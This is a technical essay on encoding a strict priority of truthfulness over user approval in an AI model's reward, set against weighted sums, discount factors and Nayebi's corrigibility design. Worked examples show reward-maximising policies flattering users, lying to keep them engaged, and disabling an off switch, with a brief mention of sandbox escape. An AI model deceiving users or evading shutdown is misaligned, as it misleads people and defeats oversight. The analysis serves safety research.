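Under Safety First, a safe outcome has utility (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary utility, and the infinitely bad outcome has utility (−1, 0). The safety component of a lottery is its probability of safety minus 1. If a falsehood counts as the infinitely bad outcome, the accurate reply has utility (0, 0.3), the cheerful remark has (0, 0.7), and the flattering reply has (−1, 0), whatever its approval score. Safety First therefore ranks all falsehoods as equally bad, whereas a strict priority of T over A would rank a well-liked falsehood above a disliked one.

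Safety First fits a conversation much less well than a single reply. When Shakerinava and colleagues extend the axiom to sequences of events, they find that an infinitely bad event must be terminal, meaning that nothing after it affects the utility of the history. This is because the axiom allows only one unsafe level of utility. If events after a falsehood could still matter, a second falsehood would have to make things infinitely worse again, which would require a lower level.

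Under this axiom, every continuation is equally good once the event has occurred, which is reasonable for some events. One application that Shakerinava and colleagues suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. After a single escape, what happens next might well make no difference. But an assistant makes many statements, and some will be false. After its first falsehood, the axiom gives it no more reason to correct the error than to go on flattering the user.

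The axiom can also favour the policy that tells more falsehoods. Suppose every conversation has 100 statements. One assistant makes exactly one false statement in each conversation. Another makes none in 98 per cent of its conversations and only false statements in the other 2 per cent, so it averages two per conversation. Safety First ranks the second assistant higher because its probability of a conversation without falsehoods is 0.98, while the first assistant's is 0. Summing T over statements without discounting reverses the ranking, with 99 for the first assistant and 98 for the second. A designer who wants each true statement to count should therefore use a vector reward of (T, A) at every step.

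### Best policies under a priority and under a constraint

Giving up continuity changes surprisingly little about the form of optimal policies. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1, there is always a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. It chooses one action in each state, regardless of how that state was reached. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such a policy also exists when rewards are lexicographic vectors.

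The proof handles the reward components in order of priority. It first finds the highest achievable truthfulness return from every state and deletes every action that falls short of it. All policies that use only the remaining actions are equally good on truthfulness, so approval is an ordinary reward in a smaller problem, which has a best policy by the standard theorem. The same steps apply to any further components.

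The theorem requires every discount on the diagonal of Γ to be below 1. It therefore doesn't cover Safety First, where the discount on the safety component is exactly 1 because a breach at step 1,000 is as bad as one at step 1. The gap looks fixable because the deletion step still works. In a finite problem, always choosing an action that keeps the chance of permanent safety as high as possible maximises that chance.

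Requiring a minimum level of truthfulness can lead to a different policy from giving truthfulness strict priority. Suppose a designer asks for the highest expected approval subject to an expected truthfulness of at least 0.95, and the only available replies are the accurate one and the flattering one. The best policy flatters at random 5 per cent of the time, which raises expected approval from 0.30 to 0.33. No deterministic policy that meets the constraint gets as much approval. Under a strict priority, the best policy always gives the accurate reply.

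Under the best constrained policy, a user's chance of hearing the truth can also depend on how common her question is. Suppose the limit of 5 per cent falsehoods applies across all users, one in ten asks about savings, and flattering those users gains more approval than flattering anyone else. The best policy then uses its whole allowance on them and flatters half. If only one user in a hundred asks about savings, it flatters all of them and has some of the allowance left for other users.

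According to Shakerinava and colleagues, the difference is that a strict priority violates only the continuity axiom, while a constraint also violates independence. With the limit at 0.95, the designer ranks the accurate reply above the flattering one because flattery breaks the limit. If each reply is then mixed with a 96 per cent chance of the accurate reply, both mixtures satisfy the limit. The one containing some flattery has higher approval, so her preference reverses. The two approaches agree when the designer requires perfect truthfulness and the assistant can achieve it. If it can't, the constrained problem has no solution, while the strict priority still selects the most truthful policy available.

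### What one Markov reward can express

The results so far concern utilities for all conceivable lotteries, but a developer might need only a reward that works for one particular task. Skalse and Abate (2024) address this case in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They fix the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor, and ask when a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, ranks all policies in the same order as a given rule for combining several rewards.

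Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can represent a rule for combining several rewards if and only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards with fixed weights. This is because a policy affects its return only through how often, after discounting, it takes each action in each state, and the return of any Markov reward is a linear function of those frequencies. If a combined return depends only on the truthfulness return and the approval return, it has to be linear in them too. Skalse and Abate compare this result with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a similar weighted sum for a group's utility from the utilities of its members.

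They show that no single reward can represent a lexicographic rule if at least two of its component rewards are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, equivalent rewards rank policies identically, and opposite rewards rank them in reverse order.

Whether the savings example meets this condition depends on which replies are available. If the assistant can only be accurate or flatter, T and A are opposites, since every increase in the chance of the accurate reply raises expected truthfulness and lowers expected approval. A reward of T alone then ranks every policy exactly as the strict priority does. With the cheerful remark as a third option, T and A are no longer opposites, and no single reward reproduces the strict priority. For example, under a weighted sum with w = 1,000, a policy that gives the cheerful remark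 99.99 per cent of the time and flatters otherwise scores about 1,000.6. A policy that always gives the accurate reply scores only 1,000.3, although the strict priority ranks it higher. A larger w corrects the ranking of this pair, but for any w, a small enough chance of flattery produces the same error.

The weighted sum does get the best policy right, since always giving the cheerful remark is optimal under both the strict priority and any w above 0.2. Skalse and Abate accept that matching only the best policy would be easy, because any stationary deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. They require the reward to match the whole order because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Whether this matters to a developer depends on which policies she ends up comparing. A reward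 that misranks policies only when their falsehood rates differ by less than one in 10,000 might be good enough.

Skalse and Abate also consider replacing the strict priority with a cutoff rule, which ranks policies by one reward until they reach a fixed level and by another reward after that. No single Markov reward can represent this rule either, unless the two rewards are equivalent or the cutoff never separates any policies. This also matters for rewards learned from people, because most methods for learning rewards fit a single Markov reward to the data. Skalse and Abate point out that such a model is misspecified when the preferences behind the data have some other form.

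### The "Reward is enough" dispute

These theorems bear on a broader argument about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), where "scalar" means a single number.

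In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues first establish that Silver and colleagues mean a single number. Silver and colleagues wrote that one number can combine several objectives by weighting them, balance the present against the future, and express either a taste for risk or an aversion to it. They knew of methods with several objectives but regarded these as solutions to special cases, and preferred one general method that maximises cumulative reward. Vamplew and colleagues dispute that preference. According to Skalse and Abate, Vamplew and colleagues compare the two approaches as foundations for general intelligence, taking feasibility and safety into account, and rely on qualitative arguments and biological evidence. Shakerinava and colleagues cite the reply for the claim that single-number rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

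A single reward can express weighted combinations of objectives and, by Skalse and Abate's theorem, no other combinations. Whether it can express risk aversion depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit. A designer therefore can't replace a reward with one whose return is, for example, the logarithm of the original return. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where no two routes lead to the same state. A conversation is such an environment if its state includes everything written so far, so a reward given at the end could be any function of the whole exchange. That would help a designer who wants risk aversion but not one who wants a strict priority, because a single reward already fails in the savings example with three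 replies, which has only one step and so no history to add.

A defender of single-number rewards can respond to strict priorities in two ways. The first is to insist on continuity, and so deny that anyone should want a strict priority. Bowling and colleagues' result in the previous section makes this position precise, since their axioms for a single reward include continuity. The second is to settle for a single reward that gets only the best policy right. A strict priority has a stationary deterministic best policy, and a reward of 1 for each action that policy takes and 0 for every other action makes it optimal.

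The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because the designer has to know the policy before she can write that reward. A developer who already knew the right answer to every question wouldn't need reinforcement learning to find it. Shakerinava and colleagues allow that a simpler reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed, and the obvious candidate is a weighted sum with a very large w. Skalse and Abate leave for future work how much such an approximation could lose in the worst case.

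## Can a large enough weight on truthfulness do the job?

In a single task with finitely many states and actions, a weighted sum has the same best policy as a strict priority if the weight on truthfulness is large enough. Two quantities determine how large the weight must be.

Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest approval return that any policy can collect. Let δ be the smallest nonzero amount by which a deterministic policy falls short of the best policy on truthfulness. Any weight w above D/δ is enough. If the assistant can give only the accurate reply (T = 1, A = 0.3) or the flattering one (T = 0, A = 0.9), D is 0.6 and δ is 1, so w has to exceed 0.6, as in the first section.

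### Why the bound holds

Let L be a deterministic policy that is best under the strict priority, and let P be a deterministic policy with the highest weighted return.

1. P's weighted return is at least as high as L's. P can gain at most D in approval, so w times its shortfall in truthfulness can't be more than D. The shortfall is therefore at most D/w.
2. If w is above D/δ, then D/w is below δ. No deterministic policy has a shortfall between 0 and δ, so P's shortfall must be 0.
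3. P and L now tie on truthfulness, so the terms containing w cancel, and P's approval return must be at least as high as L's. But L already has the highest approval return among the most truthful policies. P ties with it there too, and is therefore also best under the strict priority.

We only need to compare deterministic policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that a weighted sum of rewards is an ordinary reward, so for any weights some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. The same holds for a strict priority, as the previous section explained, and *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) shows for a broad class of returns that if any policy is lexicographically optimal, some deterministic policy is too. Randomising can't do better than these policies, because a randomised policy's two returns are averages of the returns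 of deterministic ones. Since there are only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, δ can't be zero.

Step 1 is useful even when δ is unknown. With w = 100 and D = 0.6, the best policy under the weighted sum loses at most 0.006 of expected truthfulness. If training stops at a policy whose weighted return is e below the maximum, the limit becomes (D + e)/w. This bounds the worst-case loss, which Skalse and Abate left for future work. However, e tends to grow with w. If a policy falls 0.1 per cent short of the maximum, e is about 1 when the maximum weighted return is about 1,000, and about 10 when it is 10,000. In both cases the limit on lost truthfulness stays above 0.001, so raising w further hardly helps.

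The bound D/δ can be far higher than necessary. Suppose 1,000 users ask about their savings, the assistant can answer each one independently, and both returns are averages over the users. One flattering reply lowers average truthfulness by 0.001, so δ is 0.001, D is still 0.6, and the bound is 600. Yet any w above 0.6 is enough, because each flattering reply raises average approval by 0.0006 and lowers average truthfulness by 0.001. The exact threshold is the largest ratio of approval gained to truthfulness lost, over all policies less truthful than L. D/δ can exceed it because it divides the largest gain by the smallest loss, even if no policy has both.

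A real network can come closer to that worst case because it shares parameters across prompts. One adjustment might make every reply slightly more pleasing but also make one of them false. If it raises average approval by 0.1 and makes one true answer in 1,000 false, w has to exceed 100 to rule it out.

### The weight belongs to the task

The smaller the gap in truthfulness, the larger the weight has to be. For the two interest-rate forecasts in the first section, which were 0.01 apart in truthfulness and 0.6 apart in approval, w had to exceed 60. If they were 0.0001 apart in truthfulness, w would have to exceed 6,000. No fixed weight works for every task, because for any w, the less truthful of two such forecasts gets the higher reward when they differ in truthfulness by less than 0.6/w.

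One weight can serve many tasks if they share a lower limit on δ and an upper limit on D. Suppose every conversation has 100 replies, each with T = 0 or T = 1, and there is no discounting or randomness. Totals of truthfulness are then whole numbers, so δ is at least 1. Totals of approval differ by at most 100, so any w above 100 works for all these conversations. If the user's behaviour is random, the tasks no longer share a lower limit on δ, because two policies' expected totals can differ by any fraction.

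Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like routes and work schedules, have long known that suitable weights exist. In *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), Sherali and Soyster proved that for any linear program, a problem in which the objectives and constraints are all linear, some set of weights gives the weighted sum exactly the same solutions as the strict ranking. An earlier article, *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982), dealt with how to characterise and compute such weights. But *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that these weights depend on the numerical limits in the constraints, so a planner who changes a limit may need a new weight. *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* (2018) adds that searching for the right weights can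 take a lot of time, and proposes calculating with infinitely small weights instead.

*A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) derives such a weight for scheduling technicians at EDF, the French electricity company. The schedule must include as many minutes of jobs as possible, and cost only breaks ties. The weight on minutes is found by dividing an upper bound on the possible rise in cost by the greatest common divisor of the job lengths, then adding 1. If that divisor is 15 minutes, unequal totals differ by at least 15 minutes, which is δ here. If cost could rise by at most 30,000 euros, the weight would be 2,001.

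EDF's planners can get δ from a list of jobs, but a developer training an assistant usually can't calculate it, because that requires knowing the truthfulness returns of the best policy and its closest rival. To know those returns, the developer would already have to have solved the harder half of the problem.

The bound also depends on having finitely many options. Suppose the assistant can shade a forecast by any amount x from 0 to 0.6, which raises approval to 0.3 + x and lowers truthfulness to 1 − x². The strict priority selects x = 0. For any w of at least 1, the weighted sum is highest at x = 1/(2w), because a very small amount of shading raises approval while barely lowering truthfulness. With w = 100, x is only 0.005 and truthfulness is 0.999975, but x stays above 0 for every finite w.

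The penalty that developers subtract as a model drifts from its starting point has a similar effect. In its usual form, with strength β, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). Suppose the original model is equally likely to give the accurate reply, the flattering reply, or the cheerful remark (T = 1, A = 0.7). With β = 0.1 and w = 1, the best policy still gives the flattering reply about once in 3,000 replies, even though w is above D/δ, and raising w further lowers that rate but never to zero.

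### Nayebi's five scores

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the most fully worked-out design based on large weights. The design is for a corrigible system, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. It starts from a one-round game in which the assistant and a person each observe part of the state of the world. The assistant sends a message, which may be empty, and makes one of three moves. It can propose an action and wait for permission, disable its off switch and act, or shut itself down. If it waits, the person either lets it act or turns it off.

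The assistant maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of five scores, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with positive weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅.

| Score | What it rewards | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Waiting for permission | 1 for waiting, −1 for the other moves |
| U₂, switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | 0 if nothing changes, down to −1 |
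| U₃, truthfulness | Sending no false sentence | 1 or −1 |
| U₄, caution | Leaving a range of other objectives unaffected | 0 if nothing changes, down to −1 |
| U₅, task | Ordinary usefulness | Between −B and B |

A sentence counts as true if it matches the actual state and the assistant's observation, whatever the assistant believes. U₃ therefore measures truthfulness rather than honesty. An empty message contains no false sentence, so it scores 1.

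Besides the decreasing order, the weights have to satisfy three conditions:

- W1: α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- W2: α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- W3: α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

Nayebi describes c as the smallest negative value the caution score can take. The proof works only if this means the negative value closest to zero.

W2 and W3 are the bound D/δ in another form. A lie changes U₃ from 1 to −1, so δ is 2. Caution and task reward can together offset at most α₄ + 2Bα₅, so this is D. Dividing it by 2 gives W2. In W3, δ is |c| and D is 2Bα₅.

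To show that the best policy never lies, Nayebi takes any policy that always waits but sometimes lies. He replaces every false sentence with a true one or an empty message, and changes nothing else. The assistant's total is at most α₁ − α₃ + Bα₅ when it lies and at least α₁ + α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅ after the replacement, which is higher under W2. A policy that lies with any positive probability therefore can't be the best. Similar replacements, using W1 and W3, show that the best policy always waits and always sends a message with minimal impact. Among the true messages that remain, it chooses the one with the highest expected task score.

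Suppose B is 1, |c| is 0.1 and α₅ is 1. W3 requires α₄ to exceed 20, so let it be 21. W2 requires α₃ to exceed 11.5, but α₃ must also exceed α₄, so let it be 22. Let α₂ be 23. W1 then requires α₁ to exceed 33.5, so let it be 34. With these weights, an assistant that waits and tells the truth scores at least 34 + 22 − 21 − 1 = 34, and one that waits and lies scores at most 34 − 22 + 1 = 13.

These weights also rank the accurate reply above the flattering one in the savings example if approval is the task score, the assistant waits, and no reply affects U₂ or U₄. The accurate reply scores 34 + 22 + 0.3 = 56.3 and the flattering one 34 − 22 + 0.9 = 12.9. But the cheerful remark scores highest, at 56.7, as it does under a strict priority, and the user still thinks her money will double. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the caution score to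 prevent irreversible actions that the person hasn't approved. That doesn't protect this user, because the harm comes from what she does with her own money.

The combination is a weighted sum of bounded scores, so the assistant still maximises one number, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. Nayebi contrasts it with training methods that merge every norm into one learned number. Unlike in those methods, the designer defines the scores separately and chooses the weights. Approval can still outweigh truthfulness when the risk of a falsehood is small. With the weights above, a gain of 0.44 in the task score offsets an extra 1 per cent chance of a false message, since 0.01 × 2 × 22 = 0.44.

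This causes trouble when the assistant isn't sure what is true. It chooses its message from its observation alone, so it can't withhold a sentence only when the sentence is false. Suppose its data make a forecast 99 per cent likely to be true, and it can either state the forecast or say nothing. If it states the forecast, the person lets it act, for a task score of 0.9. If it says nothing, the person turns it off, for a task score of 0.3. Stating the forecast has an expected U₃ of 0.98, so truthfulness and task together contribute 22 × 0.98 + 0.9 = 22.46. Silence contributes 22.3. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore states the forecast and is wrong one time in 100, even though the weights satisfy all three conditions.

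Nayebi's conclusion that every message is true therefore needs the further assumption that the assistant's observation determines which sentences are true. Without it, δ shrinks from 2 to 2q, where q is the chance that a sentence is false, and the right-hand side of W2 has to be divided by q. For q = 0.01, α₃ has to exceed 1,150, and α₁ has to rise with it. As with the two forecasts, the required weights have no upper limit, because q can be arbitrarily small. The assistant could avoid the problem by saying only what its data show, if its language allows that and the person finds it convincing enough.

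The weights in this example stay small because deference and truthfulness jump from −1 to 1. If each of the four higher scores could change in steps of 0.1, each weight would have to be large enough for a 0.1 change in its score to outweigh the full range of all the scores below it. The same calculation would then require α₁ to exceed 53,000. Nayebi's extensions to many rounds and to imperfectly learned scores need even wider margins, and Nayebi lists automatic adjustment of the weights as future work.

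### What very large weights cost

A designer who doesn't know δ could choose an enormous w, but in practice this makes approval hard to compute with and learn from. *Working With Multiple Objective*, part of the manual for the widely used optimisation program Gurobi, advises against very large and very small weights. Large weights can cause numerical difficulties, and a very small one can make an objective's contribution smaller than the program's tolerance, so that the objective has effectively no influence on the result. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that with two objectives, only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. Replacing wT + A with T + A/w therefore keeps the ranking but swaps a very large weight for a very small one.

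Computers store numbers with limited precision. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. Near 6,000, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 32 apart. With w = 6,000, the accurate reply scores 6,000.3 and the cheerful remark 6,000.7, and both round to the same number. Dividing by w doesn't help, because 1.00005 and 1.00012 both round to 1. The two scores stay distinct in a 32-bit format, but at w = 100,000,000 they become equal there too, and approval no longer decides ties.

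Dividing by w also changes the result of training if the developer leaves the drift penalty unchanged. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the best policy was about 55 times as likely to give the cheerful remark as the accurate reply. If the reward is T + A/100, it is only 1.04 times as likely, so approval has almost no influence on the choice between true replies.

Large weights also affect the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. The gradient of the weighted return is w times the gradient for truthfulness plus the gradient for approval. Consider a simple policy with one adjustable number per reply, which starts out equally likely to give the accurate, cheerful and flattering replies. With w = 1,000, the gradient is 111.00 for the accurate reply, 111.13 for the cheerful one and −222.13 for the flattering one. The difference between the two true replies is about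 one two-thousandth of the gradient's length. To keep training stable, a developer has to take much smaller steps than she would for approval alone, so the policy learns very slowly which true reply people prefer.

If flattery disappeared completely, the truthfulness term would be the same for every reply and would drop out of the gradient, so the assistant could then learn from approval. Real assistants keep making mistakes, though, and with a large w each mistake adds a lot of noise to the reward. Suppose one answer in 100 is false in each of two styles, and raters score one style 0.4 higher than the other. With w = 100, truthfulness gives the reward a standard deviation of about 10, and it takes about 5,000 replies in each style before the difference in average reward is twice its standard error. With w = 1,000 it takes about 500,000, because the number grows with the square of w. Normalising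 the combined reward doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference and the noise by the same factor.

The weights get much larger with many ranked objectives. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier, 2022) describes how some airlines schedule pilots strictly by seniority, so that a junior pilot's wishes count only when granting them leaves senior pilots no worse off. If M is an upper bound on any pilot's score, a weighted sum can give the most senior of m pilots a weight of M^(m−1), the next M^(m−2), and so on. With 100 pilots and M = 100, the largest weight is 10^198. An ordinary 64-bit number keeps about 16 significant digits, enough for the scores of roughly eight pilots. Earlier researchers concluded that airlines had to optimise for one pilot at a time. Tellache and colleagues instead built the lexicographic comparison into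 the algorithm, and solved problems from Air France with up to 150 pilots.

Experiments with only two objectives have more mixed results. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* compares the weighted sum with a sequential method, which first maximises the minutes of jobs and then minimises cost without giving up any minutes. On 15 medium-sized problems with an eight-hour limit, the weighted and sequential versions of its main algorithm each matched the best result for minutes in 14. The weighted version also had the lowest cost in only 4 cases, against 11 for the sequential one. With a more direct formulation of the same problems, the weighted version did better on minutes, with 11 best results against 6, and neither version ever had the lowest cost. These programs search through possible schedules and don't train networks, so we can infer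 little from the figures about how large the effect would be for an assistant. Still, in the main algorithm the weighted sum did as well as the sequential method on the objective with the large weight and worse on the other, as the gradient calculation also predicts for approval.

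## What do common discount factors do to the priority?

If a falsehood lowers truthfulness at the same step as it raises approval, the discount factor has no effect on the weight required. A flattering reply at step t lowers the truthfulness return by γᵗ and raises the approval return by 0.6γᵗ. The factor γᵗ cancels, so any w above 0.6 is enough, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.999. The general bound D/δ does depend on γ and can be far larger than the weight needed. In a conversation of 100 replies with γ = 0.9, D is about 6 and δ, the truthfulness return lost to one falsehood in the last reply, is 0.9⁹⁹, so D/δ is about 200,000.

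The discount factor does matter when the gain and the cost arrive at different times.

### Lasting approval and late penalties

Suppose one flattering reply wins the user over so completely that she rates it and every later reply 0.9, even the accurate ones she would otherwise have rated 0.3. A single falsehood then raises approval by a = 0.6 at every step from that point on. The approval return rises by

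a + γa + γ²a + … = a/(1−γ)

while the truthfulness return falls by only 1, so w must exceed a/(1−γ). That is 10a for γ = 0.9, 100a for 0.99 and 1,000a for 0.999, or 6, 60 and 600 in this example. The longer the horizon, the more of the approval gained by the falsehood gets counted. If the conversation ends, its length limits the requirement. With 50 replies and γ = 1, w has to exceed 50a, which is 30.

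Delaying the penalty has the opposite effect. Suppose the user likes the flattering reply and rates later replies as usual, but a fact-checker doesn't mark the reply as false until n steps later. The approval counts in full, but the penalty is multiplied by γⁿ, so w must exceed a/γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 2.7a for a delay of 100 steps and 152a for 500. With γ = 0.9, it is about 38,000a for a delay of 100 steps.

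If the approval lasts and the penalty is late, w must exceed

a / ((1−γ)γⁿ)

| Delay before the penalty (steps) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10a | 100a | 1,000a |
| 10 | 29a | 111a | 1,010a |
| 100 | 376,000a | 273a | 1,105a |
| 500 | about 8 × 10²³a | 15,200a | 1,649a |

The required weight is lowest at γ = n/(n+1), which maximizes (1−γ)γⁿ. The effective horizon is then n + 1, one step longer than the delay. For n = 100, this gives γ ≈ 0.990 and a weight of about 273a. If the designer can choose γ to suit the delay, the required weight for long delays is roughly 2.7na, so it grows only linearly with n.

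This compromise is necessary only if the user keeps giving higher ratings after the falsehood is discovered. If the extra approval stops then, the requirement is a(γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ⁿ), which falls as γ rises, to a minimum of na at γ = 1.

A developer can often avoid the delay. Training usually works on recorded conversations, so if a checker finds the falsehood before the update, the developer can subtract the penalty at the step where the assistant made the statement, which removes the factor γⁿ. This doesn't help with falsehoods that nobody discovers until after training, such as a savings forecast that fails ten years later.

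### Truth now against truth later

Putting more weight on truthfulness, however large the weight, doesn't settle a conflict between one true statement now and several later ones. In the first section, giving total truthfulness strict priority led the assistant to lie to a touchy user so that she would stay for more true answers. The same priority can also lead the assistant to tell a lie that prevents other falsehoods.

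Suppose that after an accurate reply, the savings user looks for something that really will double her money. She asks ten questions about individual shares, and the assistant's best answers are true 60 per cent of the time. If the assistant flatters her instead, she is content and asks ten questions about compound interest, all of which it answers correctly. With γ = 0.9, the ten later steps have a total weight of 5.86. The accurate reply gives a truthfulness return of 1 + 0.6 × 5.86, or 4.52, and the flattering reply gives 5.86. Applying the priority to the total return therefore selects flattery, as it does for any γ above about 0.72. Raising w makes no difference, because flattery already has the higher truthfulness return.

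A rule applied to each statement selects the accurate reply at any γ, because it compares only the replies available now. This can lead to four expected false statements later instead of one now. The better outcome depends on whether the designer wants the assistant never to choose a falsehood or wants users to hear as few falsehoods as possible.

The two versions agree when γ is low enough. All the steps after the present one have a combined weight of γ/(1−γ), which is less than 1 if γ is below 1/2. In that case, one certain falsehood now outweighs all the later falsehoods it could prevent. If the available replies differ in truthfulness by only 0.01, the combined weight must be below 0.01, so γ must be below about 0.0099.

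For larger values of γ, an assistant that follows the priority over the total will accept a falsehood now to prevent several soon, but it still gives little weight to distant ones. With γ = 0.9, an endless run of falsehoods that starts 22 steps from now has a total weight of 0.985, so the assistant would accept the whole run to avoid one falsehood now. With γ = 0.99, the run would have to start at least 459 steps away for the assistant to make the same choice.

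Changing the scale and the available replies can also make the two versions agree at any γ. Suppose the designer uses the first section's other scale, which scores a true statement 0 and a false one −1, and the assistant can always decline to answer for a score of 0. The highest possible total is then 0, and only a policy that never states a falsehood reaches it. The assistant can give the accurate reply about savings and decline to recommend shares. This depends on the assistant recognising when it should decline.

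### Different discounts for truth and approval

An ordinary return has a single γ, so the designer must use the same horizon for both aims. The two-component theorem for an infinitely bad event by Shakerinava and colleagues leaves the safety component undiscounted and gives the second component its own discount. The second component also multiplies the reward at each step by the probability that the rest of the history stays safe. If falsehood were the infinitely bad event and an accurate reply with A = 0.3 left a 10 per cent chance of a later falsehood, that reply would contribute 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the second component.

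Even without treating one falsehood as infinitely bad, a designer could discount truthfulness by γ_T and approval by γ_A. In a weighted sum, the requirement for lasting approval and a late penalty becomes

w > a / ((1−γ_A)γ_Tⁿ)

With γ_T = 0.999, γ_A = 0.9 and a delay of 100 steps, w only has to exceed 11a, compared with at least 273a for any single γ. If truthfulness isn't discounted, 10a is enough for every delay.

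The relative weight of truthfulness now changes with time, and at step t it is w(γ_T/γ_A)ᵗ. Suppose w = 0.5, the discounts are the two above, and the user keeps asking about her savings. At the start, the best plan is to flatter her twice and answer accurately from the third question on, because 0.5 × 1.11² is 0.616, which exceeds the 0.6 that flattery gains in approval. But if the assistant recalculates at every question, it counts each one as step 0 and flatters her again, so it never gives the accurate answer it planned.

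With w above 0.6, this plan is stable because truth outweighs approval at every step. But if approval has the longer horizon, no initial weight is enough to keep truth ahead indefinitely. With γ_T = 0.9, γ_A = 0.99 and w = 1,000, the plan made at the start has 78 accurate replies, then flattering ones from the 79th on.

A lexicographic comparison avoids this problem because it has no relative weight that can change over time. Multiplying the truthfulness returns of both options by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher, and approval still decides only ties. This is why preferences stay stable over time under the separate discounts in the general theorem by Shakerinava and colleagues. A designer who instead adds the truthfulness and approval returns together has to check every step at which the weight on truthfulness might have become too small.

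### Nayebi's guarantee over many rounds

The five-score design adds up its scores, so its guarantees over time depend on the discount factor γ. Nayebi extends the one-round game to N rounds, in which the assistant can also create other agents that inherit its scores. The assistant receives the weighted sum of the five scores in each round and maximises the discounted total. Theorem 3 bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without permission, shuts itself down, lies, or causes avoidable impact, even if the learned scores and the assistant's planning are slightly wrong.

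The theorem uses three margins, which are the least that correcting each kind of failure gains within one round:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, for failing to wait for permission
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, for lying
- Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, for avoidable impact

As before, α₁ to α₅ are the weights, B is the limit on the task score, and c is the negative caution score closest to zero.

To see what a lie in round t costs, Nayebi replaces it with a true or empty message and compares the two returns. The correction gains at least Δ₂ in that round, but it may change everything that happens afterwards. No round's reward can be larger in size than B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, so each later round can lose at most 2B_max. Relative to round t, the later losses add up to at most

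ε₀ = 2B_max γ/(1−γ)

Each of the three margins therefore has to exceed ε₀.

One step of the proof needs a small repair. Nayebi subtracts ε₀ in full but later treats it as multiplied by the probability P of the failure. Without that multiplication, the bound on P would stay above zero even with perfect learning and planning. The multiplication is justified because the original and corrected policies behave identically unless the failure occurs, so the later loss can arise only with probability P.

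The condition on the margins is a bigger problem. In the previous section, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfied all the one-round conditions with B = 1 and |c| = 0.1. Their margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, and B_max is 101. With γ = 0.9, ε₀ is 1,818. These weights would satisfy the condition only if γ were below about 0.0005.

Other weights allow higher discount factors, but not much higher. In an appendix to the preprint, Nayebi considers each margin separately. Raising α₁ increases Δ₁ faster than it increases ε₀ if γ is below 1/2, and raising α₃ does the same for Δ₂. Raising α₄ works for Δ₃ if γ is below |c|/(2+|c|), which is at most 1/3. Nayebi concludes that all three conditions can hold together if γ is below the smaller of these limits, and proposes clipping the reward when γ is higher.

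That conclusion overlooks the order of the weights. Since α₁, α₂ and α₃ must all be larger than α₄, raising α₄ forces them up too, and B_max is always more than 4α₄. The third margin is at most α₄. It can exceed ε₀ only if

α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1−γ)

which means that γ must be below 1/9.

Including the other two margins lowers the limit further. With the weights measured in units of ε₀, each margin must exceed 1. The third margin requires α₄ > 1, and α₂ and α₃ must be larger still. The first margin requires α₁ to exceed (1 + 2α₃ + α₄)/2, which is more than 2. B_max is therefore above 5, and since ε₀ is 1 in these units, 10γ/(1−γ) must be less than 1. This gives γ < 1/11.

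The designer can get as close to this limit as they like by using weights close to the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 : 1, with a tiny weight on the task. For γ = 1/12 and |c| = 1, the weights 2.1, 1.02, 1.01 and 1 work if Bα₅ is 0.01. At γ = 1/11, the effective horizon is 1.1 rounds, and all future rounds together count for a tenth as much as the present one. If |c| is 0.1, the limit falls to 1/92.

Clipping rewards can't make the condition hold at common discount factors. Suppose the developer limits each round's total reward to between −M and M. The loss in each later round is then at most 2M, which lowers ε₀ to 2Mγ/(1−γ). But correcting a lie can't gain more than 2M either, so no margin can exceed ε₀ once γ reaches 1/2. Choosing a smaller M doesn't help, because it reduces ε₀ and the largest possible gain by the same factor. Nor does clipping only the task score, because the limit of 1/11 already assumes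 that the task contributes almost nothing.

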